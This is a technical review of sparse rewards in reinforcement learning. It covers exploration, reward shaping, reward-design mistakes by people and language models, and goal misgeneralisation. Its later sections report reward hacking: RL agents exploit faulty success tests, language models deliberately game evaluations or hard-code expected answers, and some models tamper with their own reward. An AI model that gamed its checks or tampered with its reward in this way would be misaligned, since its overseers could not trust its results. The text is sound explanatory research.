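| 20 | 420 | 2,097,150 | 12 hours |
| 30 | 930 | 2.1 billion | 16 months |

More actions make the lock much harder. With ten actions at each step and only one of them correct, a ten-step lock takes about seven years.

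Robot tasks often partly resemble the lock, since an arm that drops a block has to pick it up again. Riedmiller and colleagues address this by adding other simple sparse rewards, such as rewards for touching or moving an object. The agent learns a separate policy for each reward and switches between them during an episode. A policy that moves a block leaves the arm close to it, so the lifting policy is more likely to earn its first reward.

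*Hindsight relabelling* uses failed attempts. If an arm slides a puck to the wrong spot, the algorithm also stores the attempt as if that spot had been the target, so the agent has a success to learn from. A *curriculum* starts with easy versions of the task, such as ones where the agent starts close to the goal, and makes them harder as the agent improves.

### Spreading value back from the goal

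An agent rarely learns a whole task from one success, because it still has to work out which of its earlier actions helped. This problem is known as *credit assignment*.

Suppose a Q-learning agent is in a corridor with five steps to the goal, R = 1 and γ = 0.9. Every estimate starts at zero, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target. The first success raises the estimate for the last step to 0.1. The other estimates stay at zero, because the target for each earlier step depends on the value of the next state, which was still zero when the agent passed through.

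The second success raises the estimate for the fourth step to 0.009. The estimate for the first step stays at zero until the fifth success, when it rises to 0.0000066. Until then, an agent at the start of the corridor has no basis for choosing a direction. Algorithms that replay stored experience or update several steps at once spread value faster, but they also need a first success.

### Learning to do nothing

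Untrained agents usually fail more often than they succeed, so a large failure penalty can stop an agent from practising. Suppose a robot can wait for a return of 0 or try to cross a narrow bridge, with a reward of R = 1 for crossing and a penalty of P = 10 for falling. At first it crosses 10 percent of the time, and practice would raise this to 99 percent.

Ignoring discounting, an attempt by the untrained robot is worth 0.1 − 9 = −8.9, while an attempt by the practised robot is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. The optimal policy is to cross, but a robot that judges crossing by its early attempts will prefer to wait, and it does not get better at crossing while it waits.

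An attempt is worthwhile when the robot's success rate exceeds P/(R + P), where R is the reward for success and P is the penalty for failure. With R = 1, this threshold is 91 percent for P = 10, 50 percent for P = 1 and 9 percent for P = 0.1. With the smallest of these penalties, even the untrained robot would have a reason to keep trying. A penalty that suits a trained robot can therefore be too large for one that is still learning. Random exploration still produces occasional attempts, but the robot may need many of them before crossing looks worthwhile.

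The language model that declined every question after Mohamadi and colleagues trained it with a penalty of 20 fell into a similar trap.

The size of a negative reward can affect learning even when the agent cannot avoid it by doing nothing. In *Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide a puck to a target. The reward was −1 on every step when the puck was away from the target and 0 otherwise, and they added extra penalties during training.

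An extra penalty of 1 on every step produced one of the highest success rates. It lowers the return of every 60-step episode by 60, so it cannot change which policy is best. The algorithm used hindsight relabelling, and the penalty may have helped because relabelled successes kept their reward of 0 and so stood out more.

Larger penalties helped only up to a point. When the extra penalty was 5, success rose as the penalty was applied to more of the steps away from the target, up to about half of them, and then slowly fell. Vargas and colleagues trained every version with the same random seed, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

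### When sparsity is the real difficulty

A task can become harder as its rewards become denser. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines *reward density* as the share of possible moves that earn more than the ordinary reward. In a grid of 25 squares, 3 of the 101 possible moves led to the exit and earned a reward. Disabling up to four unrewarded moves raised the density slightly, from 2.97 to as much as 3.09 percent, but an agent that moved at random then reached the exit less often.

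Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that the difficulty often comes from steps that are necessary for success but earn no reward, which they call *zero-incentive dynamics*. Their main test is a cooperative grid game in which agents earn 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit. An agent that walks into a laser of another colour dies, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour so that others can pass. The team must cross the lasers to finish, but it earns nothing for crossing them.

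The researchers trained five algorithms for 4 million steps on a map with four agents and three lasers. Two of the algorithms, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to identify useful subgoals on their own. Neither did better than VDN, a more general algorithm that had failed on this map in earlier work. Once the researchers added a reward for crossing lasers, all the algorithms learned to bring the whole team to the exit.

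On a smaller map with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts delayed the crossing reward by 0 to 4 steps. The agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner, although reward density was the same in every version. The researchers conclude that no existing method can deal with unrewarded subgoals, but they base this broad claim on two subgoal algorithms and one game. Their fix also requires the designer to know the subgoals in advance.

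*Spatial but not temporal reward sparsity drives slow policy learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) compares the effects of a small target and a late reward. In its mathematical model, an agent chooses a sequence of velocities and then receives a reward that depends mostly on how close it ends up to a target. A small penalty for effort favours slow, steady movement. The agent adds random variation to its velocities and gradually shifts its average velocities towards those that led to higher rewards.

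Suppose the agent's average endpoint starts d widths from the target, where a width combines the size of the target with the spread of the agent's random movements. When d is well above 1, the learning time is roughly proportional to

e^(d²/2) / d²

By this formula, an agent that starts 4 widths away needs about 19 times as long as one that starts 3 widths away. Starting 5 widths away takes 58 times as long as starting 4 widths away. The agent hardly ever hits the target from that far away, so it gets almost no information about which way to move.

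Learning time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent has to match the target. It does not grow with the number of steps in an episode, provided the agent's initial endpoints are equally spread out. A longer episode mainly adds a second phase of learning, in which an agent that can already reach the target straightens its path to save effort.

The pursuit model differs from the combination lock, where every extra step doubles the search time. In the pursuit model, a later step to the right can make up for a step too far left, because only the sum of the movements matters. Every step in the lock has to be correct, so adding one is more like adding a dimension to the target. The laser game is somewhere in between, because agents can wander without losing progress but must cooperate correctly at each laser.

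Vastola and Rajan also show how a curriculum can help. If the agent makes larger random movements when far from the target and smaller ones as it gets closer, learning time grows with the cube of the initial distance instead of exponentially. Learning time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A similar effect can arise without a designer. When the target's position varies a lot between episodes and the agent receives information about it, learning temporarily makes the agent's response to that information less accurate. The agent's endpoints spread out, and it hits the target more often. But the model is much simpler than most control tasks because it has no failure region, the agent cannot react to anything during an episode, and it learns each step's velocity separately.

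### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Designers often add extra rewards so that the agent does not have to find the final reward by chance, but these can change the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point (recounted in Klassen, 2016). In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards designers can add without changing the task.

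In their method, *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. States closer to the goal might have a higher potential, for example. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, starting in s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

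The potentials of s₁ and s₂ cancel, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is again −Φ(s₀).

Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policies stay the best. The cyclist could no longer gain extra reward by riding in circles. However, the potential must be zero at both success and failure. A positive potential at the goal, for example, would act as an extra success reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original reward, can change the best policy in some environments.

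Shaping can still make learning much faster. If Φ(s) is the highest expected return from s, the average shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every worse action. The agent can then tell good actions from bad ones after a single step, without waiting for value to spread back from the goal.

Designers do not know these returns in advance, but a rough estimate can help. Ng, Harada and Russell tested one on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves go in the intended direction at least 80 percent of the time. Their potential was minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8. This sped up learning, and so did a potential half that size.

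Wiewiora (2011) proved that potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential Φ(s) instead of zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this equivalence holds for agents that keep their estimates in a table but not necessarily for those that use neural networks. Where it holds, shaping follows Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints about how to reach the goal in the initial estimates and leave the goal itself unchanged.

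For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot make an agent prefer to stay away from failure if the original reward does not. Take the windless corridor with five safe cells, and let the potential be the distance to the nearest failure cell, so that it is 3 in the middle and 1 at either end. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts in cell 3 receives these discounted extra rewards:

| Policy | First step | Second step | All later steps | Total |
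|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 3 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −2.94 | −3.00 |
| Walk to cell 1 and stay there | −1.02 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −3.00 |

Walking to the edge loses more reward at first but less on every later step, and both policies end up with the same total. During training, shaping may still lead the agent to settle in the middle, because the theorem covers which policies are best and not the order in which the agent learns. Once its estimates are accurate, though, the agent has no reason to stay there. A designer who wants a safety margin has to change which policy is best.

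### What the trained agent pursues

An agent can do very well in training and still have learned something other than the designer's goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0.

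Langosco and colleagues trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

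The reward correctly described the task, but during training it did not favour the intended behaviour, because an agent that always went right collected as much reward as one that looked for the coin. This is another tie between policies, like the one between the middle and the edge of the corridor, and it mattered as soon as the levels changed.

Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

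Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two networks, one for choosing actions and the other for estimating values. Across 950 images from the game, the estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall passable. The estimated value was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two networks had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

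More varied training levels largely prevented the error. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

Sparse rewards may make this problem more likely. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or that the agents achieve more often. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

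In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues more generally that advanced reinforcement learning usually would not produce *reward optimisers*, although many people expected it to. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

The argument is that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but training has not strengthened any tendency to seek the button. A robot that cares about tidying would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so could change what the robot cares about.

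Some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest return, which might include pressing the button. Turner replies that these proofs require the agent to try everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, but it just as strongly favours agents that pursue anything that reliably comes with reward. Turner later limited the essay's claims to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world.

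Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that an agent that understands its situation well should get more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded for than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour that behaviour. In his view, missing experience would protect the intended goal only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that human feedback makes small mismatches common, because an agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the person will like.

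Steve Byrnes took a middle position, writing that such agents will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. An agent may come to value the task early in training, while reward and task completion still coincide, and later avoid experiences that would change what it values. *Two Notions of a Goal* responds to Turner by distinguishing the measure of success used in training from the states that a trained agent tries to bring about. In CoinRun, for example, success in training meant getting the coin, but the trained agent headed for the end of the level.

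*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent language models often reason about how they will be evaluated and deliberately take unwanted actions to score well. Earlier agents mostly found such tricks by accident.

Turner replied in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from seeking the reward signal itself. A model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass, while one that rewrites its own reward function is seeking the signal. An Anthropic experiment gradually encouraged models to tamper with their reward, but they did so in far fewer than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

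The distinction is useful, but Turner's original definition does not draw it so clearly. A model that reliably hard-codes the expected answers, knowing its program does not work, is choosing reward over completing the task. Turner also now considers true reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen an existing tendency to seek reward.

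## How people misread these rewards, and checks that catch it

A trained agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward describes the right one. People also make mistakes before training begins, either by thinking a reward requires more than it does or by writing one whose best policy is not the behaviour they want.

### Keeping the pole upright

In Gymnasium's Cart Pole documentation, the reward is +1 per step because the goal is to "keep the pole upright for as long as possible." But the reward depends only on whether the pole and cart stay within their limits.

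The gap is wider in one of Riedmiller's 2005 experiments. The paper describes the task as balancing a pole "at the upright position", but the cost is zero until the pole tips past 90 degrees. A controller that let the pole swing 20 degrees to either side for the full 300-second test would have counted as a complete success. Riedmiller knew this, because he classes pole balancing as an avoidance task in the same paper. A reader who takes "upright" literally is probably imagining something closer to his regulator task, which has a narrow tolerance around a set point.

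Some policies keep a pole balanced but do badly once it has fallen, and counting balanced steps does not reveal this weakness. In the mailing-list thread that Sharma started, Chuck Anderson, whose networks learned pole balancing in 1987, recommended starting the simulation from many different states and watching what the policy does.

A reward that penalizes falling gives the agent no preference for staying as far from failure as it can. Someone who reads "keep the pole upright" next to the penalty could easily infer that it does, because a person who fears a fall usually keeps well back from the edge. Neither Gymnasium nor Riedmiller makes that claim.

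### Experts who ranked the states

Better evidence of misreading comes from people who had to write a reward themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent for a small game called Hungry Thirsty.

The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

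A sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, matches this aim exactly. The experts could choose any four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards submitted by experts had a best policy that did the task properly, compared with only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each reward directly, so the failures come from the rewards rather than from slow or unlucky training.

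Most of the experts, again 83 percent, chose their numbers by ranking how good each state is. Participant 25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger:

| State | Participant 25's reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 1 |
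| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

The ranking is sensible, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent earns 2.7 walking to the food without getting thirsty, earns 10 eating for ten steps (the average time before it gets thirsty), and loses 9 walking back thirsty. The trip earns about 3.7 over 28 steps.

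An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, or 8.4 over the same 28 steps. If it is briefly thirsty on a tenth of those steps, it still earns about 4.8. The trip was also lucky, since the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food about 61 percent of the time. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Under the sparse reward, the same trip earns 10 and staying at the water earns nothing.

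Distance matters because the small reward for being hungry but not thirsty adds up during a long wait. With the food three steps away, the equivalent trip earns 7.9 over 16 steps, while staying at the water earns at most 4.8. A designer who tested only that layout could easily miss the problem.

Only 30 percent of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing this did not always help. Participant 23 pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

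The experts did not need to take this risk, because every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. Even so, 97 percent of them added rewards or penalties for other states. Booth and colleagues later trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards that the experts had tried. For two of the algorithms, the sparse reward performed best.

Trial and error can also tie a reward to the algorithm the designer is using. Among the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant 20 gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm for a reward that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The study covers one small game and an hour's work, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger projects. But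 in a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published rewards contain similar errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars. For nine of the papers, they could estimate the return of two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked.

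Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. Knox (2024), in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, shows how this can happen with a reward of +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while a parked car has 0. The crash penalty cancels only one stretch of progress, even though the designer may consider a crash the worst event in the task.

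For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk is acceptable under each one. They added a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and looked for the *indifference point*, the probability p of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If parking returns 0, p is the familiar threshold P/(R + P), where R is now the return of the whole successful trip and −P is the return of the crashed one.

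In 2018, Isele and colleagues gave a car crossing an intersection a sparse reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Without the step penalty, the break-even success probability p is 10/11, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than ten crossings per crash. Counting the crash as half a crossing, the break-even rate is one collision per 10.5 crossings. If a crossing were 100 metres long, the car could crash about once per kilometre before the reward stopped favouring driving.

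Knox and colleagues converted all nine indifference points into kilometres per collision and compared them with human drivers. None of the rewards required safer driving than the paper's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Under the strictest reward, driving was still better than parking for a car that crashed 4,666 times as often as that teenager.

The human estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate of sober teenagers by 37. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and the calculations leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But the human estimate would have to be off by a factor of several thousand to close the gap.

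An obvious remedy is to make the penalty much larger. If the designer will accept at most one crash in 100,000 trips, for example, the penalty must be about 100,000 times the success reward. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that such a penalty would stop the agent from learning, because a car that drives badly at first would do best never to move. The robot that stops practising on a narrow bridge has the same problem.

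They reply that the penalty that encourages useful practice depends on how well the agent currently drives, while the true reward describes what people want and should not change with the agent's skill. A designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The smaller penalty is then only a temporary aid to learning, and the agent finishes training on the reward the designer intended.

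The learning software can undo even a well-chosen penalty. Knox warns about *clipping*, in which an algorithm limits every reward to a fixed range, and gives the example of +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If that range is −1 to +1, as in the original version of DQN, the collision penalty becomes −1. A car that maximizes the clipped reward would then drive whenever its chance of arriving is above 50 percent.

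### Goals and rewards for non-experts

One possible remedy for these mistakes is to have people state goals and leave rewards to the software. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared the two with fifteen participants, most of whom had no training in AI. They watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they had to specify the behaviour once as a goal, by choosing facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by giving points for actions taken while certain facts were true.

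Only 18 percent of the goals were correct, compared with 47 percent of the rewards, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right. Many participants had listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", when the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. A reward can include such a step, but requiring it in a final goal makes the task impossible.

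The advantage disappeared in two follow-up studies. When the videos showed which facts had become false, five new participants got 73 percent of goals and 67 percent of rewards right. In a simpler version of the suitcase task, where 15 participants gave points for facts alone, both figures were 67 percent.

Another 15 participants picked which of three videos matched a given goal or reward. They were right 93 percent of the time for goals and 91 percent for rewards. People still preferred goals, and in the main study writing a reward took about 80 percent longer than writing a goal.

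These results do not contradict the findings about experts, because the tasks left out the random outcomes and endless loops that had caused the experts trouble. Participants never had to weigh a risk of failure or notice that a small reward could add up forever.

The scoring was also lenient. A reward counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was among the best under that reward, even if other behaviours were equally good. By that standard, a reward of zero everywhere is correct for any video. Such ties accounted for 9 of the 47 percentage points in the main study.

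### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues turned their review into eight checks that a designer can make on any reward. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, but failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | What it found in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to do the task, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers added such hints, and none of the 8 examined closely gave a guarantee |
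| Preference order | A trip that everyone agrees is worse but has a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards favoured the crash over parking |
| Risk tolerance | An indifference point that accepts too much risk | All 9 rewards accepted more crashes than the drunk-teenager estimate |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the agent learns because it pays | A racing car kept to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
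| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward leaves out | Example: passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Example: penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | A designer who adjusts the reward until one algorithm behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits the reward, discount factor, ending rules or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

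The check for missing outcomes would catch the misreading of the pole-balancing reward, because a designer who wants the pole vertical would look for that outcome in the reward and not find it.

The checks on preference order and risk tolerance need only arithmetic, so a designer can make them before training anything. The method is to write down a few trajectories, rank them and calculate their returns. For Cart Pole's default reward, three are enough:

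| Trajectory | Designer's ranking | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Pole vertical and cart central for 500 steps | Best | 500 |
| Pole swinging to 11 degrees on either side for 500 steps | Middle | 500 |
| Pole vertical until it falls at step 300 | Worst | 300 |

The reward correctly ranks the fall last but ties the other two. Knox also recommends ranking gambles, because a reward can rank every certain outcome correctly and still encourage too much risk. Suppose arriving returns 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for parking, but few people would ride in a car with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

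### Scoring a reward against a person's preferences

With more than a handful of trajectories, a single score is easier to follow than a list of returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of trajectories or gambles, and the coefficient measures how well the returns agree with those comparisons:

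score = (agree − disagree) / √[(agree + disagree + reward ties) × (agree + disagree + human ties)]

"Agree" is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and "disagree" is the number they rank in opposite orders. "Reward ties" is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and "human ties" is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

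In the driving example, arriving, parking, crashing and the 90 percent gamble form six pairs. The reward ranks five correctly but puts the gamble above parking, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For the three Cart Pole trajectories, the reward ranks two pairs correctly and ties the third, so it scores 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The score can therefore reveal a missing preference for a safety margin, but only if the comparison includes a trajectory that runs close to failure.

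Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the score, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent when they also had a chart of the rankings. The researchers had generated the "expert" preferences from the game's true objective, so the participants had a more reliable guide than a real expert would provide.

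Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two existing ones. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Everyone could see the returns for 15 pairs of video clips and which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the alignment score.

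Agents trained on the rewards of those six practitioners landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it. The researchers then trained reward models that automatically maximise a smooth version of the score.

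A complicated task may need many more comparisons. In Hungry Thirsty, a ranking of 12 trajectories (66 pairs) gave scores that closely tracked those from 1,200 trajectories. In a racing simulator, however, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that it took about 100 comparisons for the score to be comfortably better than guessing at predicting which trained agents people would prefer. The paper's main experiments had collected at most 40.

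Collecting trajectories can require a simulator and some trained agents. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids this with EARS, which learns a reward from preferences between imagined trajectories. In tests where the preferences came from a known true reward, EARS produced better-aligned rewards overall than other methods that never sample the environment. Direct prompting did slightly better than EARS on the tasks where every method scored well, but much worse on the rest.

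### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can check a reward only in the situations they think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore has the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as a complete description of it.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot and tests it on paved paths and grass. The reward has no term for ice because the tests included none. An ordinary agent that later encounters ice will treat it as harmless. In inverse reward design, the agent infers which true objectives could have led the designer to write this reward for those tests. An objective with a large penalty for ice explains the reward as well as one with no penalty, so the agent remains uncertain about ice and plans cautiously.

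Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this approach can reduce the harmful side effects of badly specified rewards and the exploitation of their loopholes. In the study by Booth and colleagues, many experts wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout but not in the hard one, which supports the idea behind the approach. But the approach relies on the reward working in the situations the designer had in mind. If the reward leads to the wrong behaviour there, as Participant 25's could, the agent will draw the wrong conclusions from it.

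### Debugging rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and they make some of the same mistakes as people. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to add rewards to sparse-reward tasks in which an agent must navigate a grid, often collecting a key and opening a door. In one case, the model gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect this reward and completed the task only about 5 percent of the time.

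Wang and colleagues catch such errors with a short training run of 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 percent, the system warns that the agent may be collecting added rewards without finishing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 percent, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak. The language model then receives the results and any warnings and rewrites its code, up to three times.

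| Rewards used in training | Success with a key and door | Success in a corridor maze |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Added rewards, written once | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Rewritten after seeing only the results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Rewritten with a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Rewritten with the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the improvement came from the general list of mistakes. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure. When Wang and colleagues also gave the list and a full description of the software to models that wrote the reward only once, rewriting it had no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks.

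The warnings can also be wrong. In a small test on the corridor maze, turning off the warning about collecting added rewards raised the success rate from 71 to 100 percent, apparently because the model had been responding to the warning by changing code that already worked. In a task that requires getting past lava, agents succeeded 54 percent of the time with the rewritten rewards and 64 percent with the sparse reward alone.

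The method measures success separately from the added rewards, so it can detect an agent that is walking in circles. It therefore relies on a correct success test, and an agent that passes a faulty test will set off neither warning.

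## When the test for success or failure is wrong

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. People often recommend sparse rewards to protect against it, because an agent cannot collect intermediate rewards in a loop if there are none.

Sparse rewards need a test that decides whether a state counts as success or failure. The test may be a few lines of code, a sensor, a trained model or a person's judgement. If it is wrong, the agent can learn to satisfy it without doing the task. This problem differs from misjudging the size of a penalty, and from goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the test is right.

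### What sparse rewards prevent

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning. In one, an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and received the game's points as its reward. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It did not finish the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. With a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, circling would have earned nothing.

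If success ends the episode, the agent can collect the success reward only once. A shortcut then has to lead to a state that passes the success test.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit, shows both the benefit of sparse rewards and its limit. When agents were also rewarded for damaging the enemy, they let some enemy units regenerate their shields so that they could damage them again. Removing the extra rewards removed the reason to do this. Rewards then rose during training, but instead of learning to fight, the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, after which StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

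A faulty success test can easily make a shortcut score higher than doing the real task. Suppose a policy that does the task succeeds 40 percent of the time at step 200, while a shortcut passes the test 95 percent of the time at step 20. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the expected return is about 0.05 for doing the task and 0.78 for the shortcut. A purely sparse reward has no other term that could offset this difference.

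Checking the test on ordinary attempts may not reveal its errors. Even if the test is right on 999 attempts out of 1,000, an agent that can reproduce the one exception at will can pass every time.

### Success tests that accept the wrong state

In NetHack, a dungeon game, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods often failed. An agent trained with Motif, a method that adds rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress, succeeded 40 percent of the time.

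Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent did this without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every creature on the screen keep changing appearance. Eventually a creature next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward code counted this as success.

Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. The researchers suspect that Motif's extra rewards made the agent explore more deeply and discover rarer parts of the game. Sparse rewards may therefore seem hard to hack partly because a weak agent seldom finds any reward, deserved or not. An agent that explores better may find an existing mistake in the test.

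OpenAI researchers used another faulty test in Minecraft, where they rewarded an agent for obtaining items such as a crafting table. A glitch in the game's menus let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent still got the reward, even though the item was useless. Without a real crafting table, it could not make a pickaxe or anything that required one.

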